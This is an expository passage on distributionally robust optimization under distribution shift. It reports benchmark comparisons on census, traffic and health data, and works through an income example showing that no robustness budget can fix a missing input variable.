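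Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared 22 methods, including DRO, on census and traffic data. They tried 200 settings of each method and recorded every model's accuracy on both source and target data. These results show how well an analyst with only source data could have chosen among the models.

They also split each fall in accuracy into the part due to a change in the mix of inputs, such as a larger share of older people, and the part due to a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. The table gives the fall for XGBoost, a standard gradient-boosted tree model. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that source accuracy explains across all the models.

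| Prediction task and shift | Fall in accuracy, points | Share due to a changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
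| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Accuracy on held-out source records was a good guide to accuracy after the shift when mainly the mix of people changed, but a poor one for Puerto Rico and almost useless for Oregon. Using it to choose a radius in those two cases would have been close to guessing. Liu, Wang and colleagues created the shift from younger to older people artificially, by resampling Californians. Among 169 real pairs of places or years where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome was the main cause in at least 80%.

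The methods ranked differently under different shifts, and DRO's accuracy varied widely with its settings. In a 2026 journal version, Liu, Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 45 methods, eight datasets and 172 source-target pairs. They found robust methods no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how they tuned it mattered more than the choice of ambiguity set or its radius.

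*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports similar results in two tasks when comparing the best result from each method. In predicting sepsis, DRO and an ordinary neural network both had an accuracy of 98.8% at the source and 92.5% at the target. LightGBM reached 92.8% at the target. In predicting unemployment, DRO had a target accuracy of 96.1% and the ordinary network 96.0%, a difference within the margin of error. All three models lost about 6 percentage points in the sepsis task, so the small gaps there can't be due to a lack of real shift.

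DRO has a better case when the aim is to protect the worst-served group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods that don't know which group each training record belongs to. These are the averages over five datasets, including one that uses the χ² divergence, which measures the squared change in each record's weight:

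| Method | Mean score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| DRO with CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| DRO with χ² divergence | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| DRO with KL divergence | 69.0 | 43.2 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 |

DRO with the χ² divergence raised the worst-group score by about 3 points and lowered the mean by about 2, a trade-off many hospitals or lenders would accept. The KL version lowered both scores, and its results varied widely between datasets. Its worst-group score was 9.6 points above the ordinary network's on one dataset and 9.1 points below it on another. XGBoost, with no protection against shift, beat the CVaR and KL versions on both averages. An analyst who chose a sensible radius for the wrong distance, or who focused on the radius instead of the type of model, could easily have ended up with a worse system.

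Some benchmarks leave little room for any robust method to succeed. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in several widely used datasets, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. They compared each model's error rate on the smaller group with the lowest that a model of the same type could have achieved there. The gap was small, so even a perfect choice of radius could have gained very little on these datasets, and a poor result for DRO there shows only that it wasn't needed. The gaps were much larger for several of the real shifts between states and cities.

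### When no budget would have helped

After a shift, an analyst with target data can test every budget. If a different budget would have led to a good decision, the original was the wrong size. If none would have, the ambiguity set allowed for the wrong kind of change, or the model lacked information needed for the decision.

A smaller guess at the size of the shift would have avoided the excess stock in the lot-sizing study. The seller's set covered the right distance, but DRO prepared for a shortage of product 2, because that shortage would have been more expensive, and demand rose for product 1 instead. Changing the radius would at best have brought the seller's order closer to the ordinary one.

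Even an ambiguity set that contains the target distribution can fail in this way. Suppose a model uses only education to predict whether people earn a high income. In both the source and target distributions, 70% of graduates who speak the main business language fluently earn a high income, compared with 20% of other graduates. At the source, 90% of graduates are fluent, so the model predicts a high income for every graduate and is wrong for 35% of them. At the target, only 10% are fluent, so the same prediction is wrong for 75%, while predicting a low income would be wrong for only 25%.

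A KL budget of 0.34 on graduates' incomes is large enough to include the target. Within that budget, predicting a high income is wrong for at most about 75% of graduates, but predicting a low income could be wrong for about 98%, so DRO still predicts a high income. A larger budget never reverses this choice, because low-income graduates were the minority at the source, and predicting a low income therefore has a higher worst-case error at every budget until both errors reach 100%. Satisficing also predicts a high income, since predicting a low income has a higher error at the source as well.

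If the model's inputs also include fluency, it can predict a high income for fluent graduates and a low income for the rest. Without any protection against shift, its error rate is then 29% at the source and 21% at the target.

Liu, Wang and colleagues found a similar result in the real income data. Adding a census variable on people's ability to speak English raised XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.4% to 79.7%, but barely changed it in California, from 81.7% to 81.8%. Most of the accuracy lost in Puerto Rico had come from a missing input, much as LightGBM's failure in the health survey came from relying too heavily on home visits.

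They also developed a way to find where the relation has changed. They train a classifier to tell source records from target records, and use its predictions to reweight both samples to a population that the two places share. They then fit separate models to the source and target outcomes, and use a small decision tree to describe the people for whom the two models' predictions differ most. When they compared California with Puerto Rico, these people included college-educated women over 30 who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance and law.

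An analyst can use such a description to decide which new records or inputs to collect. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried adding 250 records from the target to the 20,000 from California, drawn either at random or from the group the tree had identified. They present the case study as an illustration rather than a rigorous test, but they conclude from their wider comparison that even a small validation sample from the target helps a great deal. The analyst can use it to compare budgets on the new population, and may also find that the problem lies in the inputs and that no budget will solve it.
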